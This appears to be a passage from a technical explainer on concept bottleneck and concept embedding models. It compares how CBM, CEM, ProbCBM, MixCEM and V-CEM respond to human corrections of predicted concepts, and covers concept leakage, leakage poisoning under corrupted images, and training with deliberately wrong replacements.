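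Which concepts a helper gets wrong can matter more than how many mistakes they make. The benchmark also used a language model as the helper, giving it a larger version of each image. Like the expert, it answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but its answers about knees were no better than chance. After one correction from the language model, the CBM's accuracy was 83.9%, slightly lower than without help. When the program exchanged only the two helpers' answers about knees, their results swapped almost exactly, with the CBM reaching 88.5% with the language model and 84.0% with the expert. A builder should therefore compare people's accuracy with the encoder's on each concept, and ask people only about the concepts on which they are more accurate.

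#### Confirming a guess is not neutral

The benchmark also tests what happens when the program intervenes with the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. This adds no information, but it lowered the CEM's accuracy by 16.4 points on the robots selected for correction. Intervening with the true values instead raised accuracy by 18.0 points on the same robots.

The knee example shows how this can happen. A score near 0.5 passes the encoder's uncertainty to $f$, but rounding it replaces that uncertainty with a definite value that is wrong about half the time. The plain CBM's accuracy did not change, which suggests that its label predictor already received rounded values.

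With a CEM, a person who clicks "correct" without checking the concept can make the prediction worse. The interface should leave each concept at its predicted probability unless the person has checked it.

### Why the probabilistic CBM hardly responded

The benchmark also includes the probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors. An intervention replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", which is the same for every image.

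ProbCBM's weakness is clearest under a second labelling rule, which depends on only three concepts and makes 87.5% of the robots the same type. The table shows percent accuracy with perfect help, averaged over four seeds.

| Model | No help | One concept | Three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 83.9 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| CEM | 86.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 |
| ProbCBM | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 91.6 |

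Without human intervention, ProbCBM assigns every robot to the common type, and a few corrections rarely change that. This is because training fits each concept's two replacement vectors, "present" and "absent", to the concept encoder's output, and the encoder performs at chance on two of the three concepts that determine the label. For each of those two concepts, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so choosing between them barely changes the input to $f$.

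A CEM avoids this because RandInt lets the label loss shape its vectors. If knees help to identify the type, the label loss pushes the "present" and "absent" vectors apart, even when the encoder can't detect the knees. ProbCBM also trained with a replacement probability of 0.25, so random replacement is not enough by itself, and the label loss also has to shape the representation that an intervention inserts.

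### Information that survives an intervention

In a CEM, the information that leaks into a concept's vector survives an intervention. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured leakage by how well other concepts can be predicted from each concept's representation. IntCEM scored 45.9 on CUB and 50.9 on CelebA, compared with 42.5 and 40.6 for the CEM. They do not regard the higher scores as a defect in themselves, because leaked information can help when the concept set is incomplete. IntCEM's large lead on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete, fits that view.

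*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two other leakage scores and reports that they strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. Concept-task leakage measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. Interconcept leakage measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* calculated both scores for models trained with the missing foot shapes. The last column of the table shows how much perfect help improved each model, averaged over corrections of up to one, up to three and all concepts. The energy-based model scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together.

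| Model | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 6.9 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | 2.1 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −1.4 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | 3.1 |

Among the first three models, those with more leakage gain less. The energy-based model is an exception because it predicts the label directly from the image until someone intervenes. Its concept scores look clean because the label prediction doesn't use them. With only four models and leakage scores from a single seed, this is weak evidence.

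Leakage does more harm when the training labels for the concepts come from an image model instead of people. In the benchmark's test on 25 CUB species, one CBM learned from concept labels based on CLIP's similarity scores between images and concept names. Correcting all its concepts with the human annotations lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%, although this was a single run. The same corrections raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. On the robots, replacing the concept scores of a CBM trained on an image model's labels with its own rounded predictions lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with the true values. Much of the damage therefore came from erasing the extra information in the scores.

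### Leakage poisoning

The 2025 paper *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* is a partial reply to the argument that leakage helps. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that leaked information can become harmful when test images differ from the training images, an effect they call leakage poisoning.

In their main test, they set up to 10% of the colour values in each image to the minimum or maximum. This corruption reduced a plain CBM's accuracy on CUB from 71.0% to 14.4%. But after a program corrected every concept, the CBM reached 98.0% on both clean and corrupted images. Each correction replaces a concept's score with a constant, so after all the corrections, nothing from the corrupted image reaches $f$.

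A CEM does not recover in this way. Correcting a concept selects the right vector, but the encoder computed that vector from the corrupted image. Even with every concept correct, the vectors from corrupted images clustered separately from those of clean images, and the CEM remained much less accurate on the corrupted images.

Training for intervention can reduce poisoning even when it increases leakage. IntCEM had higher leakage scores than the CEM in 2023, but in the 2025 tests it responded better to interventions on corrupted images. After correction, its vectors also stayed closer to those it produced for clean images. Its accuracy on corrupted images was still well below its accuracy on familiar ones.

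Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person supplies some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those values. If a model fails this test, predicting from those values without the image could be more accurate.

### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM splits each concept vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. It makes a prediction as follows:

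1. For each concept $i$, look up two global vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^+$ for "present" and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^-$ for "absent". Training learns these vectors, and they are the same for every image.
2. Compute two residual vectors, $\mathbf{r}_i^+$ and $\mathbf{r}_i^-$, from the image. These can carry information that the named concepts leave out.
3. Add the global and residual vectors and use the sums to predict the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present.
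4. Shrink the residuals according to the uncertainty of that prediction:

$$\mathbf{c}_i^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\,\mathbf{r}_i^{\pm}.$$

5. Mix $\mathbf{c}_i^+$ and $\mathbf{c}_i^-$ according to $\hat{p}_i$, as in a CEM, and pass the result to $f$. An intervention sets the mixing probability to 0 or 1.

The entropy $H$ is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at complete certainty. About 92% of the residual remains at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Shrinking the residual under uncertainty helps because the encoder is usually less certain about corrupted images.

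Suppose the global "present" vector is $(2, 0)$ and a corrupted image produces a residual of $(-3, 4)$. If the encoder predicts 0.6, the shrinking step keeps only 2.9% of the residual. When a person confirms that the concept is present, $f$ receives about $(1.91, 0.12)$, which is close to the global vector. Without the shrinking step, it would receive $(-1, 4)$. The protection fails if the encoder is confident about the corrupted image. At a prediction of 0.99, $f$ would receive about $(-0.76, 3.68)$.

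To support this design, training adds a label loss on the global vectors alone, selected by the true concept values, so that $f$ can still predict well without the residuals. Training also uses RandInt and drops residuals at random. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 50 such random draws. After training, the concept probabilities are recalibrated on validation images, because the shrinking works only if the model's uncertainty is realistic. Those images are familiar, so recalibration can't guarantee realistic uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

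The label loss on the global vectors seems to matter most. In tests on a quarter of the CUB-Incomplete training data, giving this loss a small weight made interventions less effective on both clean and corrupted images. Training without randomly dropping residuals made little difference on CUB-Incomplete, but it hurt on corrupted CelebA images. With the global label loss, MixCEM remained receptive to interventions even when the concept loss had zero weight.

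#### Results on familiar and shifted images

On familiar images, MixCEM matches or beats IntCEM after interventions and usually loses less accuracy without them. Its concept predictions are slightly worse than the CEM's, with a mean concept AUC between 0.3 and 2.1 points lower on the six tasks. Its concept AUC is higher than IntCEM's by 3.7 points on CUB and 9.1 points on AwA2.

MixCEM's advantage is larger on shifted images. The table gives its approximate lead over the other two models, usually where that lead was largest. In the digit task, the models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers.

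| Change to the test images | Lead over CEM | Lead over IntCEM |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted colour values, AwA2-Incomplete | up to 48% | up to 41% |
| Reduced to a quarter of their size | up to 20 points | up to 20 points |
| House numbers instead of handwritten digits, all concepts corrected | 31 points of AUC | 7 points of AUC |

MixCEM also met the bounded-intervenability standard on most tasks with corrupted colour values. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch of the CelebA curve, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to noisy concept labels. With every concept corrected, MixCEM beat a classifier that received only the true concepts on AwA2-Incomplete and CelebA, so some useful information from the corrupted images must have reached $f$.

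MixCEM offers much weaker protection without intervention. On CUB-Incomplete, both MixCEM and the CEM reach about 74% accuracy on clean images, but with 5% of the colour values corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy fell to 29.7% and the CEM's to 24.1%. MixCEM makes a person's help effective again, but someone still has to notice that the image is unusual and intervene.

Another test used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which each species has one kind of background in training and another in testing. With an incomplete concept set and every concept corrected, MixCEM's accuracy on the new backgrounds was more than 10 points higher than IntCEM's. But with the complete concept set and no intervention, ProbCBM and the plain CBM were more accurate than MixCEM. Their concept representations leave $f$ less able to rely on the background.

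All of these tests assume the person can still recognise the concepts. The program supplies true values however badly the image is corrupted, while a real person may misread a blurred wing or not see it at all. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list unreadable concepts as a likely failure, because nobody can correct them. Wrong answers are also a risk, because MixCEM relies more on the selected global vector when the image is unclear, which is when a person is most likely to select the wrong one.

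MixCEM trained more slowly than a CEM on some tasks, taking 50.0 seconds per epoch on CUB and 59.9 on CIFAR-10, but it trained faster than IntCEM on all six.

### V-CEM replaces the whole vector

V-CEM is stricter because an intervention replaces a concept's whole image-dependent vector with a typical one. This removes everything a corrupted image contributed to that vector, as in a plain CBM. A term in the training loss keeps the image-dependent vectors close to the typical ones.

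In De Santis and colleagues' experiments on images and text, V-CEM was about as accurate as a CEM on familiar inputs and responded to interventions about as well as a plain CBM on unfamiliar ones. V-CEM addresses leakage poisoning more directly than MixCEM because it doesn't depend on the encoder being uncertain about corrupted images.

The disadvantage appears when the concept set is incomplete. Once a person has corrected every concept, $f$ receives only typical vectors and can't use the image to distinguish classes that share the same concepts, which CelebA requires. ProbCBM also inserts fixed vectors, and in the 2025 MixCEM experiments it did much worse than MixCEM after interventions on the incomplete tasks. V-CEM therefore suits tasks with a nearly complete concept set and unreliable images, while MixCEM suits tasks where the concept set is far from complete.

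Neither design protects against a person who enters the wrong value. V-CEM may be more vulnerable than a CEM, because the typical vector for the wrong answer contains no information from the image that could contradict it.

### Training with some wrong replacements

An obvious remedy for human error is to make some of the replacements wrong during training. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is wrong, a replaced value is no longer certain, and $f$ can learn to weigh it against other evidence. In the simplest case, where errors are equally likely in both directions and independent of everything else, an answer of "present" should multiply the odds that the concept is present by

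$$\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This also shows how much it reduces receptiveness. Suppose the rest of the evidence gives a concept a 5% probability, but a person correctly says the concept is present. The table shows the probability that an ideal model would then assign to it.

| Share of wrong replacements in training | Factor applied to the odds | Probability after a correct answer |
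|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 100% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% |
| 5% | 19 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 32% |
| 20% | 4 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 | 5% |

A model trained for a helper who is wrong 20% of the time would largely discount this correction, even though the correction is right. That is the best policy with such a helper, but it wastes the help of someone more reliable. The share of wrong replacements in training should therefore match the error rate of the people who will use the model.

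The model also needs other evidence to check the person's answer against. In a plain CBM, an intervention overwrites the encoder's score for that concept, so only the other concepts can reveal an error. They can do this on CUB, where many features together identify a species, but not on the CelebA task, where each concept is a separate digit of the class number and a single wrong digit gives the wrong class. A CEM could do better, because the vector that a wrong answer selects may still contain information about what is in the image.

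However, wrong replacements could damage a CEM in another way. When the program marks a concept as absent from an image that shows it, the label loss trains the "absent" vector on that image. If this happens often, both vectors learn to identify the same species, so switching between them has less effect on the label.

There is little evidence on this method. The energy-based CBM in *Measuring What Matters* follows the model's original code, which flips 20% of the concepts in 20% of the training examples, or 4% of the values overall. The flips affect only the loss term for predicting the label from the concepts. With the rule's concepts and every concept corrected, this model reached 91.0% with perfect help and 85.4% with the expert. The 5.6-point gap is close to the plain CBM's 6.0 and larger than the CEM's 4.6, so the flips gave no obvious protection. But the benchmark did not include the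 same model trained without flips, and 4% is far below the expert's error rate of 20%.

Hill and colleagues' HiCEM was accidentally trained in the same way, since some of its automatically discovered sub-concept labels were probably wrong. Correcting those sub-concepts still usually helped, but the experiments did not compare different error rates.

An easier option is to leave training unchanged and adjust the value the interface enters. In the red-wings example, the interface could set the probability to 0.17 instead of 1. For a robot's knees, where the encoder's score is about 0.5, an answer of "present" from the 80% expert would become 0.8. A CEM trained with RandInt is trained on intermediate probabilities, since most of its predicted concepts keep their own scores during training. This method needs calibrated concept scores and an estimate of the person's accuracy on each concept, but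 the same model can then give a specialist's answers more weight than a novice's.

A builder who still prefers to train with wrong replacements should make them resemble real mistakes, for example by swapping one wing colour for another within its group instead of flipping single concepts at random. The builder should then test the model with both perfect answers and realistic error rates, and plot an intervention curve for each. If the curve with perfect answers becomes much flatter, the model has become robust mainly by giving less weight to all corrections.
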